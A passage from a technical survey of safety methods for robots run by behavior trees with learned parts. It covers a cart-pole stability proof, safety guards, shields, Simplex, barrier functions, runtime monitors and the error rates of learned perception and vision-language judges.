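
Sprague and Ögren apply the two-region theorem to a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. The cart's position is y, its speed v, the pole's angle from upright θ and its angular velocity ω. The controller sets the cart's acceleration u, up to a maximum u_max. In units that make the pole's length 1, the equations are

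dy/dt = v, dv/dt = u, dθ/dt = ω, dω/dt = sin θ − u cos θ.

The model-based controller, from *A Global Stabilization Strategy for an Inverted Pendulum* (Srinivasan, Huguenin and colleagues, 2002), uses a single control law to swing the pole up and balance it. Its stability proof accounts for the limit on u. Srinivasan, Huguenin and Bonvin later tested the controller on laboratory equipment in *Global Stabilization of an Inverted Pendulum* (2009). If the pole starts at rest, hanging straight down, the cart stays within y_max = π²(π + u_max) of the center and its speed stays below πu_max. For u_max = 1, these limits are about 40.9 and 3.1, so the track must be about 82 pole lengths long. In a simulated swing-up from the earlier version of the paper, however, the cart initially moved only about one pole length to the side.

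The network needs tighter limits on position because it might drive the cart toward the end of the track at full power. In the worst case, the cart accelerates from rest at the center, then brakes at the same rate and stops exactly at y_max. It has to start braking halfway, at y_max/2, where v² = 2u_max · y_max/2, so its speed there is √(u_max · y_max). For u_max = 1, this confines the network to positions within about 20.4 of the center and speeds up to about 6.4. These limits leave no margin for the time between ticks. If the safety action started 0.1 time units late and the network kept accelerating until then, the cart would overrun the end of the track by about 1.3 pole lengths.

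The network has three hidden layers of 50 units, and its output layer keeps u within the permitted range. Sprague and Ögren trained it by behavioral cloning, not reinforcement learning, to imitate 354,918 pairs of states and control inputs from optimal swing-ups. *Learning Dynamic-Objective Policies from a Class of Optimal Trajectories* (Sprague, Izzo and Ögren, 2019) describes how to produce such data in bulk by solving one optimal-control problem and adapting its solution to many similar ones. The swing-ups minimize effort (α = 0), but the tree measures time (α = 1), so a slow policy can miss the deadline. The network's mean squared error in copying single control inputs was about 0.0021 on the training data and 0.0023 on the held-out tenth. The final paper does not report how often or how quickly the complete tree swings up the pole, since its example is a proof that the theorem applies.

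This proof has two faults as printed. The first is in the unsafe region, which Sprague and Ögren write as the product of two sets, positions beyond 40.9 and speeds above 6.4. A state is unsafe only if both position and speed are out of bounds, so a cart that has rolled off the end of the track at speed 5 counts as safe. The theorem also requires the safety action to work from every state outside this region, which it cannot do. A cart at position 40 moving outward at speed 10 is outside the region, but even with full braking it passes the end of the track at speed 9.9.

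Replacing "and" with "or" would not be enough. A cart at position 40 with speed 6 is within both limits and needs another 18 units to stop. The unsafe region should instead contain every state from which full braking can no longer stop the cart on the track. For a cart moving outward on the right, these are the states with

y + v²/(2u_max) > y_max.

The limits on the network are consistent with this definition, since 20.4 + 20.4 gives the full 40.9, allowing for rounding. The error is therefore in the definition of danger, not in the calculation of when to intervene.

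The second fault is in the small safety region, which requires the cart to be at rest in the center with the pole hanging still. The safety action chooses u from only the cart's position and speed. The pole's energy, ω²/2 + cos θ, changes at the rate −uω cos θ, which is zero once the cart has stopped and u = 0. With no friction in the equations, the pole generally swings forever and the state never reaches the small region. The earlier version requires only that the cart be near the center and almost at rest, which the safety action can achieve. But the limits of 40.9 and 3.1 apply to a pole that starts at rest, so the engineer would need new limits for one that is still swinging. A safety action that also damped the pole would avoid this problem.

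### What the guarantee costs and what it buys

The faults do not affect the first theorem, because its proof assumes nothing about the network except that the system can carry out its control inputs. An engineer can retrain the network, enlarge it or replace it with a policy trained by reinforcement learning without changing the time bound. Proving a comparable guarantee about the network itself would require analyzing its behavior in every state the system might reach, and repeating that analysis after each round of training.

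For the same reason, a better network does not improve the guarantee. The bound is longer by T + τ_S than the time the model-based controller needs by itself, so the network is worth including only if it usually succeeds. The earlier version of the paper has simulated times that make it possible to estimate how often. The network swung up the pole in 10.25 seconds and the model-based controller in 20.16, while the combined tree took 14.79. Suppose that the deadline is 11 seconds, that no rescues occur, and that the model-based controller needs its usual 20.16 seconds after a handover. A network that succeeds with probability q then gives an expected time of

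10.25q + 31.16(1 − q),

which is below 20.16 only if q exceeds about 53%. A later deadline gives a slow network more chances to finish but makes each failure more expensive.

### When there is no proven controller

Sprague and Ögren's approach requires proofs about the other two controllers instead of the network. This works well for a cart, whose motion can be described in a few equations. It is much harder for a robot arm that picks up objects using camera images. Whether an object slips depends on friction, weight and the exact points of contact, which the images may not show. The engineer has no reliable model of f and sees only part of the state x, so the set B and the time τ_M are usually unknown. If the engineer did have a proven controller for the task, there would also be less reason to train a network for it.

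This dependence is also common outside behavior trees. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of safety filters, describes one school of thought that focuses most verification on the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes an architecture that still includes a verified safe controller, because realistic learned systems often still can't be completely verified.

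In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) avoid the need for a verified backup by checking commands while the system runs. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably avoid collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks occasionally output unsafe commands. But such a check has to predict where a command will lead, which again requires a model of the system. It also replaces only the proof of safety, so the aircraft may avoid collisions without reaching their destinations.

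The engineer could instead use a second learned policy as the reserve. Suppose tests show that it succeeds 95% of the time from ordinary starting positions. Its success rate after a handover may be far lower, because it takes over only when the first policy has failed. Those cases will include more of the transparent, slippery or half-hidden objects, and if both policies learned from similar data, they may fail on the same ones.

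The engineer can still get a weaker guarantee if the safety action has a proof and the robot can stop safely. This requires replacing the model-based controller with a leaf that stops the robot and calls for help, much as the robot in *From Dialogue to Execution* calls the staff. If stopping takes at most τ_H and keeps the robot in S₁, the robot either reaches its goal or comes to a safe stop within T + τ_S + τ_H. An arm that has just picked up a box can probably meet these conditions, but a two-legged robot may fall over if it stops mid-step.

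## Safety guards compared with shields

Sprague and Ögren's safety action protects the system whatever network is used, because the action has priority and they assume it has proven properties. Other behavior trees include similar protection without any proofs. A safety guard is a high-priority condition or subtree that takes control away from lower-priority leaves when it detects danger. Its effect depends on the states in which it takes over, called its trigger set, and on what the robot does in those states. A shield works on a finer scale, blocking or replacing individual actions that could lead to a violation of a safety specification.

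### Two forms of guard

The forklift check in Rietz and colleagues' warehouse tree is the simplest kind of guard, a condition placed before the task in a sequence. It relies on the emergency stop outside the tree. The robot will keep driving if the surrounding software only stops sending commands and the motors continue to follow the last one.

The other form has a recovery action inside the tree:

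```
Sequence
├─ Fallback
│  ├─ Safe?
│  └─ Recover
└─ Task
```

The operating region of *Recover* should be the whole trigger set, so that *Task* controls the robot only outside it. *Recover* must therefore never return Success while *Safe?* still fails, because the fallback would then succeed and *Task* would run inside the trigger set.

Özkahraman and Ögren (2020), in *Combining Control Barrier Functions and Behavior Trees for Multi-Agent Underwater Coverage Missions*, chain several such pairs in one sequence for simulated underwater robots that survey the seabed. Before a tick reaches the survey, the tree checks that the robot is clear of obstacles, has enough charge to reach its charger and is in contact with another robot. Each check has its own recovery action. Much like the general theorem for trees, their convergence result requires every action to achieve its own condition in bounded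 time and preserve the conditions to its left. They call these assumptions quite strong, and their own mission violates them because surveying always drains the battery eventually.

Guards can also protect a robot while its learned components are training. *Safeguarding Autonomous UAV Navigation* (Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) uses navigation trees that contain both explicit safety components and learned ones. An algorithm learns the tree's structure, and safe hierarchical reinforcement learning trains the learned components. In a realistic drone simulator, collisions were close to zero in both training and deployment. This is a measured rate, so it depends on the test environments.

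### Why the edge of danger is too late

Suppose the warehouse robot drives toward a shelf at v = 2 m/s, can brake at a = 2 m/s² and ticks its tree every Δt = 0.1 s. The tree can switch controllers only at a tick, so the robot may travel for up to 0.1 s before it starts to brake. It needs

vΔt + v²/(2a) = 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 m.

A guard that triggers half a meter from the shelf therefore detects the danger correctly but too late to prevent a crash. Sensor and motor delays increase the stopping distance further.

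Even 1.2 m is enough only if the robot does not speed up before the guard reacts. A learned policy might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that last tick. The robot would then cover 0.21 m, reach 2.2 m/s and need another 1.21 m to stop, or 1.42 m in total. The distance needed to stop also grows roughly with the square of the speed. At a steady 3 m/s it is 2.55 m, so the condition has to test speed as well as distance, unless something else limits the speed.

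These figures are for a shelf. A forklift approaching at 2 m/s covers another 2.2 m in the 1.1 s the robot takes to react and stop, which raises the required gap from 1.2 to 3.4 m. Even then, the forklift arrives just as the robot comes to rest, and hits it unless the driver brakes. If the driver might not brake, the recovery action must move the robot out of the way. This assumes that the guard detects the forklift, which is far from certain if its condition relies on learned perception.

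*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of methods that override unsafe commands, provides the terms for this problem. Its failure set corresponds to Colledanchise and Ögren's obstacle region. A set Ω is controlled-invariant if some controller can keep the state inside it forever, and it is a safe set if it also contains no failures. Assuming the robot can only brake, not swerve, a robot half a meter from the shelf at 2 m/s hasn't failed yet, but it isn't in any safe set.

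### How a shield chooses the allowed actions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shields from earlier work on reactive systems for use in reinforcement learning. The engineer supplies a safety specification in temporal logic and an abstract, finite-state model of the environment. Software combines the two into a game. In each round, the environment chooses an observation that the model permits, and the system then chooses an action. The system loses if the game reaches an unsafe state.

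The winning region W contains the game states from which the system can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, the software starts with all safe states and repeatedly removes those from which the environment can force the game out of the remaining set. If δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows g after observation l and action a, the shield allows the actions

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

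In one example, a valve fills a 100-liter tank. When open, it lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, while 0 to 1 liter per second flows out. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 liters, because three seconds of full inflow could add 6 liters and bring the level to 99, the upper limit in the model. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 liters, because 3 liters could flow out in the three seconds it must stay shut. A guard that waited until 98 liters could act too late, because the valve might have opened one second earlier and have to stay open for two more.

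A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions before each choice. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds enforce the specification, and that they block an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. The model can be much coarser than what the policy observes. For a simulated car, the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. Computing the shield took two seconds, and the shielded car never crashed while it learned. But the proof no longer applies if the real environment does something that the model excludes, because the game used to compute the shield is defined so that the system wins in that case.

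### Simplex and training under protection

The Simplex architecture also checks the learned controller's proposals, but hands control to a backup when one fails the check. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) develops design conditions for the safety and stability of this architecture with learned controllers. Phan and colleagues call a state recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from there. Their simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs up to 0.2 m to stop. Adding a safety distance of 0.2 m and 0.01 m for blind spots between sensors makes a state at top speed recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away. At every tick, the software simulates the network's proposed action for 0.1 s and gives control to the backup if the result would be unrecoverable. It returns control to the network only when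 the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, so this switch has hysteresis too.

While the backup controller drives, the neural version of Simplex retrains the network on the actions the network would have taken. After about 71,000 such updates, Phan and colleagues tested the network without the backup on 1,000 runs. The number of runs in which the network proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which the rover reached its target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing.

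Phan and colleagues also found that protection during training can leave a policy dependent on it. On an inverted pendulum, they trained some policies by replacing every unrecoverable action with a safe one and learning only from the replacement. In 1,000 test runs without protection, these policies chose an unrecoverable action every time, while policies trained with a large penalty for the rejected action never did. Both results held for two standard learning algorithms.

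This is consistent with the good results of Alshiekh and colleagues, who require the shield to stay on after training. They also let the learner update its estimate for a rejected action, using either a penalty or the reward earned by the replacement action. If the learner uses the replacement's reward, unsafe proposals can become part of the best policy, because the learner has found that the shield replaces them with good actions. Constraints that an engineer adds only after training create a different problem, since the policy has never learned to work within them.

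### Barrier functions in a tree

A control barrier function corrects an action gradually as danger approaches. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly on the safe set. The controller may choose only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The value of h may fall quickly while it is large but not at all once it reaches 0, so the state never crosses the boundary.

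For the robot and the shelf, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance left over after full braking. If the robot's acceleration is u, then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a), which is 0 under full braking. With α(h) = h per second, the rule becomes

u ≤ a(h/v − 1).

When the robot is moving at 2 m/s and is 3 m from the shelf, it must not accelerate. At 2 m it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 1 m it must brake fully. The formula assumes continuous control, so a robot that ticks ten times a second needs some extra distance.

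Özkahraman and Ögren attach such a function to every condition in their tree. Each leaf has a preferred action, which could come from a trained policy, and executes the closest action that satisfies the constraints from higher-priority conditions. A leaf's position in the tree determines its constraints, so a robot must keep the charger in view while docking but not while surveying. Özkahraman and Ögren prove that all conditions become true in finite time if the constraints never conflict and the robot can always progress toward the next condition at some minimum rate.

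In a small simulation, a robot had to reach a point without entering an area too close to obstacles. With ordinary guards, it repeatedly entered the area and backed out until its battery ran down. With barrier functions, it moved along the edge of the area. When it no longer had enough charge for the detour, no action satisfied all the constraints, so the controller dropped the lowest-priority one and took the robot through the area.

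Their functions use only distance, which works because they model the robots as points that can change velocity instantly. A robot with limited brakes needs a function like the one above. The printed battery condition also contains a mistake. It reserves charge equal to the distance to the charger divided by a constant k, plus a margin, but it should multiply by k, because in the battery equation the robot uses k units of charge per unit of distance. For k = 2 and a distance of 10, the printed condition reserves 5 units plus the margin for a trip that needs 20.

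### When a guard is as strong as a shield

Hsu and colleagues describe all these methods as combinations of a monitor, a fallback controller and a rule for intervening. The monitor allows an action only if the fallback could keep the system safe afterward under any disturbance within the assumed limits. Under their general theorem, the system then stays safe with any task policy, even if the fallback never runs.

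The theorem as printed needs one more premise. A cautious monitor may approve a move into a state and then reject every action there, including the fallback's, and the definitions do not restrict what the filter does next. This problem is avoided if the filter runs the fallback whenever the monitor rejects the proposed action. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) takes three methods that rely on such a fallback and compares the sets of states in which each does not override the original controller.

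| | Safety guard | Shield | Simplex | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The state is in the trigger set | An action could lead out of the winning region | An action would lead to an unrecoverable state | An action would lower h too fast |
| Response | Replaces the controller | Blocks or replaces one action | Replaces the controller until it is safe to return | Adjusts one action |
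| Model | None at runtime, but the threshold needs one | Finite model of the environment | Motion model and recoverable region | Equations of motion and h |
| Looking ahead | Only through the threshold | Indefinitely, within the model | One step, then through the recoverable region | Through the choice of h |
| Training | Restricts the states a leaf explores | Restricts its actions | Allows retraining while the backup drives | Adjusts exploratory actions |
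| Proof | Safety, if threshold and recovery are suitable | Specification holds if the model does | Safety for any network | The state stays where h ≥ 0 |

In continuous time, a guard gives the same guarantee as a shield under almost exactly these conditions: its trigger set is the complement of a safe set Ω, and its recovery action takes over at the boundary and keeps Ω invariant. With ticks, the guard must trigger earlier, for the same reason that Colledanchise and Ögren's theorem on safeguarding subtrees limits the task's step length. Let K be the set of states in which *Safe?* succeeds. From any state in K, every action available to the task must lead to a state in Ω within one tick, and *Recover* must keep the state in Ω whenever it runs. The guard is then equivalent to a shield that permits every action in K and only the recovery action in the rest of Ω.

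Such a guard is safe but coarse. At 2 m/s, it has to brake whenever the robot is within 1.42 m of the shelf, in case the policy accelerates. At 1.3 m, a shield would block full acceleration but let the robot hold its speed for another tick, because the robot would then have 1.1 m left and need only 1.0 m to stop.

The difference is larger when a single command can cause the damage. Suppose the robot carries a box over a glass table that would break if the box fell. The policy could open the suction cup at any moment, so K contains no state in which the box is above the table. The guard would have to take over for the whole crossing, while a shield would remove only the command to let go.

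A guard is weaker than a shield if its trigger leaves too little safety margin or its recovery action does not work, as when the robot stops in front of a moving forklift. A guard can also lack the information it needs. For example, a condition that reads only the water level cannot enforce the three-second rule for the valve, because the level does not show when the valve last moved. The engineer can fix this by adding a timer to the state.

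### Shields built from data

All these proofs depend on a model, which a simulator can sometimes provide. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically from a grid-world simulator, and its shield removes actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. A real warehouse has no source code to generate a model from, so an engineer has to estimate how often a forklift swerves or a box slips.

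In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each unknown probability with an interval that contains the true value with high confidence. They then compute the shield using the worst values in the intervals. Suppose the forklift has not swerved in any of 100 observed passes. The raw frequency is 0, so a shield built on it would not account for swerving. The 95% interval they use extends to about 3.6%, or to 31% after only 10 passes. In a full model the intervals are wider, because the permitted error has to cover all the transitions together.

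They prove that, with the chosen confidence, every policy the shield permits meets the required safety probability in the real environment. In simulations with up to 20,000 samples per state and action, shields built on raw frequencies often fell short of this probability when there were few samples. Agents with robust shields met it but earned less reward, and with very few samples these shields sometimes could not be built. Each measurement covered only 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measured rates. The proof requires the engineer to know which transitions are possible, or at least how rare a possible transition can be, because data alone cannot rule out a transition that has never been observed.

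In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) recompute the shield while the policy trains. Suppose the risk of an action is estimated from the data at between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action, which may prevent the learner from collecting the data that would narrow the interval and allow a less cautious shield. An optimistic shield allows the action, so the learner can collect that data but is exposed to the risk in the meantime.

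Their shield also does not account for the risk the policy has already taken. If it allows a 1% chance of failure at each of 100 decisions, the total chance of failure can reach 63%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this by giving the policy a violation budget for the whole run. At each step, the shield permits only choices whose worst-case expected remaining budget is no larger than the current one.

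### Monitors around learned parts

When no usable model exists, an engineer can monitor the learned component for signs of trouble and connect the alarm to a guard. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) does something similar for a behavior tree that defends a computer network. Its monitor checks at every time step whether the agent is behaving as expected, so that human experts can deal with anomalies. Such an alarm detects unusual situations, which may be harmless, and it can miss dangers that look normal.

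*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) monitors a learned barrier function. In one experiment, a policy that takes images and text as input controlled a robot arm. Without intervention, the arm left the safe set in 83 of 180 runs with faults. When the monitor raises an alarm, the robot sets its motion command to zero and locks its joints. Stopping leaves the task unfinished, so the method then uses the recorded runs to correct the policy.

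The monitor depends on both the barrier and the policy, so changing the policy can affect the monitor. This weakens one of the main advantages of guards and shields, that engineers can replace the learned part without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that nobody had stated precisely when the safety argument is independent of the learned part, and that a widely used certification method violates the conditions for independence. Independence can be lost, for example, when engineers measure how often a monitor misses danger under one policy and then rely on that rate for a new policy that takes the robot to different places.

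## Conditions judged by learned perception

The stopping distances for guards were calculated on the assumption that *Safe?* fails in exactly the right states. Few robots have a sensor that can ensure this. If a neural network judges the condition from camera images, the tree acts on the network's output, and every proof about the tree is then about that output rather than about whether the robot is actually safe.

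### True and estimated regions

Let H be the set of states in which a condition really holds, and Ĥ the set in which the classifier returns Success. By the standard definition, which Iovino and colleagues give, a condition node's answer is always right, so H and Ĥ are the same set. With a classifier, some states lie in Ĥ but outside H and produce a false Success. Others lie in H but outside Ĥ and produce a false Failure. (Strictly, Ĥ is a set of states only if the state includes everything that affects the image, such as lighting and camera noise.)

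Operating regions are determined only by the returned statuses, so they depend on the estimate Ĥ. If *Have item?* wrongly returns Success, the robot can move to the goal with an empty suction cup. The convergence theorem still holds if the leaves meet its premises in these regions, but it then proves only that the state reaches the estimated success region. For the warehouse robot, that region may include states in which the box is on the floor beside its spot.

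The obstacle region does not shift in this way, because the classifier's output does not change which states are collisions. Therefore, no action of the task may be able to take the robot out of a safe set within one tick from any state in Ĥ, including states where *Safe?* succeeds by mistake. A larger threshold can compensate for a bounded error. The robot and the forklift, each moving at 2 m/s, needed a gap of 3.4 m, so if the detector overestimates the gap by at most 0.5 m, a measured gap of 3.9 m is enough. No threshold is sufficient if the detector sometimes misses the forklift entirely.

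Planning methods such as backward chaining also fail to account for misread conditions. *CABTO* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls an action consistent if its policy needs no preconditions beyond those in the planner's table and has exactly the listed effects. This definition compares true states before and after the action, so a tree of consistent actions can still fail because it misreads a condition. The algorithm also accepts a policy as consistent after one successful run from a sampled starting state, which is weak evidence for a property that should hold from every starting state.

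### Errors per tick

Suppose the guard triggers at 11.4 m instead of 3.4 m. The gap shrinks by 0.4 m per tick, so the detector can check for the forklift 20 times before it is too late. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a miss, the chance that all 20 miss is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if the cause of a miss, such as low sun behind the forklift, lasts for the whole approach, the risk stays at 1%. A test on single images would give a 1% miss rate in both cases. Real detectors probably have both kinds of error, and after a few checks most of the remaining risk comes from the persistent kind. If persistent errors affect 0.9% of approaches, extra checks cannot bring the risk below 0.9%.

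At ten ticks a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per tick also interrupts the task about every 100 seconds, so a five-minute job has only a 5% chance of finishing without an interruption. Requiring two Failures in a row before the robot stops would reduce this to one interruption in about 28 hours, but the robot would stop one tick later and use another 0.4 m of the gap. These figures again assume independent errors. If false alarms come in runs of ten ticks, interruptions start only about every 1,000 seconds, but the two-in-a-row rule prevents almost none of them.

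For postconditions, independent errors are the more harmful kind. The tree rechecks *Have item?* throughout a grasp and moves on at the first Success. If a 20-second grasp includes 200 checks, each with an independent 1% chance of a false Success, 87% of grasps will have at least one false Success. The wrong leaf may run for only one tick if the tree keeps rechecking, but if the software stops as soon as the root succeeds, one false Success of *Item placed?* ends the task before the item is placed.

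The harm an error does also depends on what the tree does next. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) includes a condition node that uses a large language model to decide whether to return Success or Failure. A failed condition switches off autonomous mode unless it is in a fallback that has an alternative, so a false Failure can halt the robot. In *From Dialogue to Execution*, a false Failure uses up at most the remaining retries, while nothing limits the damage from a false Success. The paper therefore advises returning Failure when uncertain.

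Returning Failure when a condition is uncertain is not always safe. It can make the robot retry an action that cannot safely be repeated. For example, a robot that wrongly concludes it has missed the blender may put in a second strawberry. Whether Failure is the cautious result also depends on how the condition is worded. It is cautious for *Safe from forklift?*, but if a tree runs an escape action only when *Forklift near?* succeeds, the robot will not try to escape when it is unsure whether a forklift is near.

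### Vision-language models as judges

Wake and colleagues tested their free-text conditions on a real robot that had to clear two cups from a table, one empty and one containing coffee. The robot had to pour out any liquid before throwing a cup away. It chose the right branch for both cups in 8 of 10 trials. In the other two, GPT-4o mistook an empty, coffee-stained cup for a full one, although the view was clear enough for a person to tell the difference. This did little harm because the robot only tried to empty an empty cup, but the opposite mistake would have put coffee in the trash. Wake and colleagues did not test whether a second look would have corrected GPT-4o's answer.

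*From Dialogue to Execution* gives its judge two images, taken just before and just after each action, but does not measure the judge's error rate separately. *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports its judge's accuracy for a system that plans with learned yes-or-no conditions. The judge, a vision-language model, classified 86.7% of these conditions correctly on one robot and 98.5% on a two-armed robot. The first robot had 11 conditions to track. If errors were independent and equally common across conditions, the judge would classify all 11 correctly only about 21% of the time, and a single error can make planning fail.

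The most extensive test of learned condition checks is *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025), although it does not use behavior trees. A model checks each action's preconditions beforehand and its effects afterward, and a conventional planner makes a new plan whenever a result is unexpected. Averaged over five open models and several prompting methods, this approach solved 46% of tasks with colored blocks but only 5% of simulated household tasks. The strongest models were almost perfect at judging whether one block was on or beside another. Their accuracy stayed below 90% for household conditions such as "open", "next to" and "reachable", even though the simulator had already filled in the conditions that the camera could not see.

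An episode could need up to 120 answers. If each answer had a 99% chance of being right and errors were independent, all 120 would be right in 30% of episodes. Many errors also seem to have been persistent. Merler and colleagues ran the models without randomness, so asking again about an unchanged image would repeat the mistake. When a model wrongly judged a precondition to be met, the robot attempted the same impossible action again and again. Neither reminding the model of the earlier failure nor asking it to reason step by step helped much. Newer models will probably have lower error rates, but the chance of at least one error will still grow with the number of answers.

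### How the controller changes the error rate

A detector's error rate on test data can differ from its error rate in use, because the controller affects which states the robot visits. Suppose a detector is wrong in 20% of views in which the arm partly hides the box and in 0.5% of all others. If the arm partly hides the box in 2.5% of the test views, the measured error rate is about 1%. If a new grasping policy approaches from above and partly hides the box in half of the views, the same detector's error rate rises to about 10%.

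Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this closed-loop distribution shift. They studied a four-legged robot that navigated between chairs, which it detected with a pretrained network. In simulation, a calibration based on the average state exceeded its permitted error rate at every level they tried. That comparison overstates the effect of the shift, because they counted a run as wrong if the network missed an obstacle at any point, while the calibration limited the average error per state. But when they increased the shift in a further experiment, the robot with this calibration also collided more often.

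A conventional planner caused the shift in these experiments. It is fairly safe to infer that a leaf trained by reinforcement learning can cause it too, since training changes which states the robot visits. The effect could also be stronger, particularly if the policy receives its reward when the detector returns Success.

A detector's reports of success are less reliable when the policy fails often, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. In *From Dialogue to Execution*, the best policy for putting a strawberry into the blender succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If a detector recognized every real success but also accepted 5% of failures, 30% of attempts would end in a true Success and 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5% in a false one, so about one reported success in ten would be false. With up to three attempts allowed, the tree would continue without the strawberry in the blender in about 7% of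 runs. For a policy that succeeds in 95% of attempts, only about one reported success in 380 would be false.

### Letting a condition return "unknown"

*Task Planning with Belief Behavior Trees* (Safronov, Colledanchise and Natale, 2020) lets a condition be true, false or unknown. An unknown condition returns Running, and a new control node, the skipper, then ticks an action that gathers information, such as turning on the light or looking at another table. This gives the condition a running region, which ordinary conditions don't have, so the convergence theorem applies only if these actions determine whether the condition is true or false within a bounded time. Otherwise, the robot may keep looking forever.

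The planner works with a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. Each node returns a belief state with a status attached to every possible state. A sequence passes only the states in which the previous child succeeded to its next child, and returns the rest to its parent. The planner simulates the tree, adds up the probabilities of the successful outcomes, and inserts more actions until the total reaches a target. The robot then runs an ordinary tree with the same structure.

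In Safronov and colleagues' example, a robot in poor light has to find a soda can with a probability of at least 90%. Turning on the light and looking once gives 50%. Adding a search of the two tables raises this to 87.5%, and a second search raises it to about 97%. These are the probabilities of at least one success in one, three and five independent looks, each with a 50% chance of success. In the test on a real robot, they hid the can during the first search, and the robot found it during the second. This tested a temporary cause of failure. If there were a 10% chance that the detector could not recognize this can, five looks would find it only 87% of the time, while the planner would still predict 97%.

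The probabilities also describe only how often the robot gets each answer when it looks. The model then treats that answer as correct, so it can represent a missing answer but not a wrong one. *Bridging Probabilistic Inference and Behavior Trees* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) puts a fuller model inside the tree's nodes, with a probability for each observation in each hidden state. This can allow for wrong answers, but it treats successive observations as independent given the hidden state. Under that assumption, two positive answers from a detector that is right 99% of the time raise even odds to 9,801 to 1. If the detector would repeat its first answer even when that answer was wrong, the odds should stay at 99 to 1.

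*Seeing is Believing* (2025), which uses pretrained models to estimate uncertainty for a planner, makes another convenient assumption, that each action either changes the world or provides information, but never both. But a robot that moves its arm for a better view of a box may also knock the box over.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a threshold with a guarantee. The engineer collects N examples with known answers and gives each a score U that measures how wrong the detector was. For a permitted error rate ε, the threshold q is the score in place ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ when the scores run from smallest to largest. Then

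P(U_new ≤ q) ≥ 1 − ε.

The score could be the amount by which a detector overestimates the gap to the forklift. With N = 99 and ε = 5%, the threshold is then the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.6 m, the guard should require a measured gap of 4.0 m instead of 3.4 m.

The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the examples and the new case would be equally probable in any order. Successive camera images don't meet this requirement, because each closely resembles the one before. A 5% error rate per tick would also permit an error every two seconds. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) deals with both problems by giving each run one score, the highest smoothed value of its anomaly measure. The threshold for this score limits how often normal runs trigger a false alarm. But because only normal runs determine the threshold, the guarantee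 does not cover missed failures.

Whole runs can also stop being exchangeable when sensors drift, hardware wears or the surroundings change. For a fixed threshold, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. With a distance of 0.1, 95% coverage could fall to 85%. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that some changes do not reduce coverage, because its coverage depends only on the distribution of states in which the policy makes errors. Starting the robot farther from obstacles, for example, may not matter. An engineer could recalibrate as conditions change, but *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) notes that robots receive correct labels only occasionally.

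Dixit and colleagues remove the controller's influence by scoring each room on the worst error from any position in it. They enlarge the detected boxes enough to cover every obstacle visible from each position, so the guarantee for a new room does not depend on the robot's route. In practice they check a fixed sample of positions, which the planner can also use. With a target of 85%, the method enlarged each box by 0.73 m, while calibration based on the average state enlarged it by 0.02 m. In a real room with 30 different arrangements of chairs, the robot stayed safe in 90% of trials with this method but hit a chair in half of them with the average-based calibration. The method assumes that obstacles stand still and that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, so it would not cover the forklift.

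A less cautious alternative is to calibrate separately in each region of the state space. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) does this and allows for a shift within each region, assuming that the distribution of errors changes only gradually with the state. That assumption may not hold if glare blinds a camera from one angle.

### Redundant sensors and checks for unfamiliar inputs

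If two independent sensors each give a false Success 1% of the time, requiring both to report Success reduces the rate to 0.01%. If each also gives a false Failure 1% of the time, the combined false Failure rate rises to almost 2%. But if half of each sensor's false Successes occur in situations where both are wrong, the combined false Success rate is at least 0.5%.

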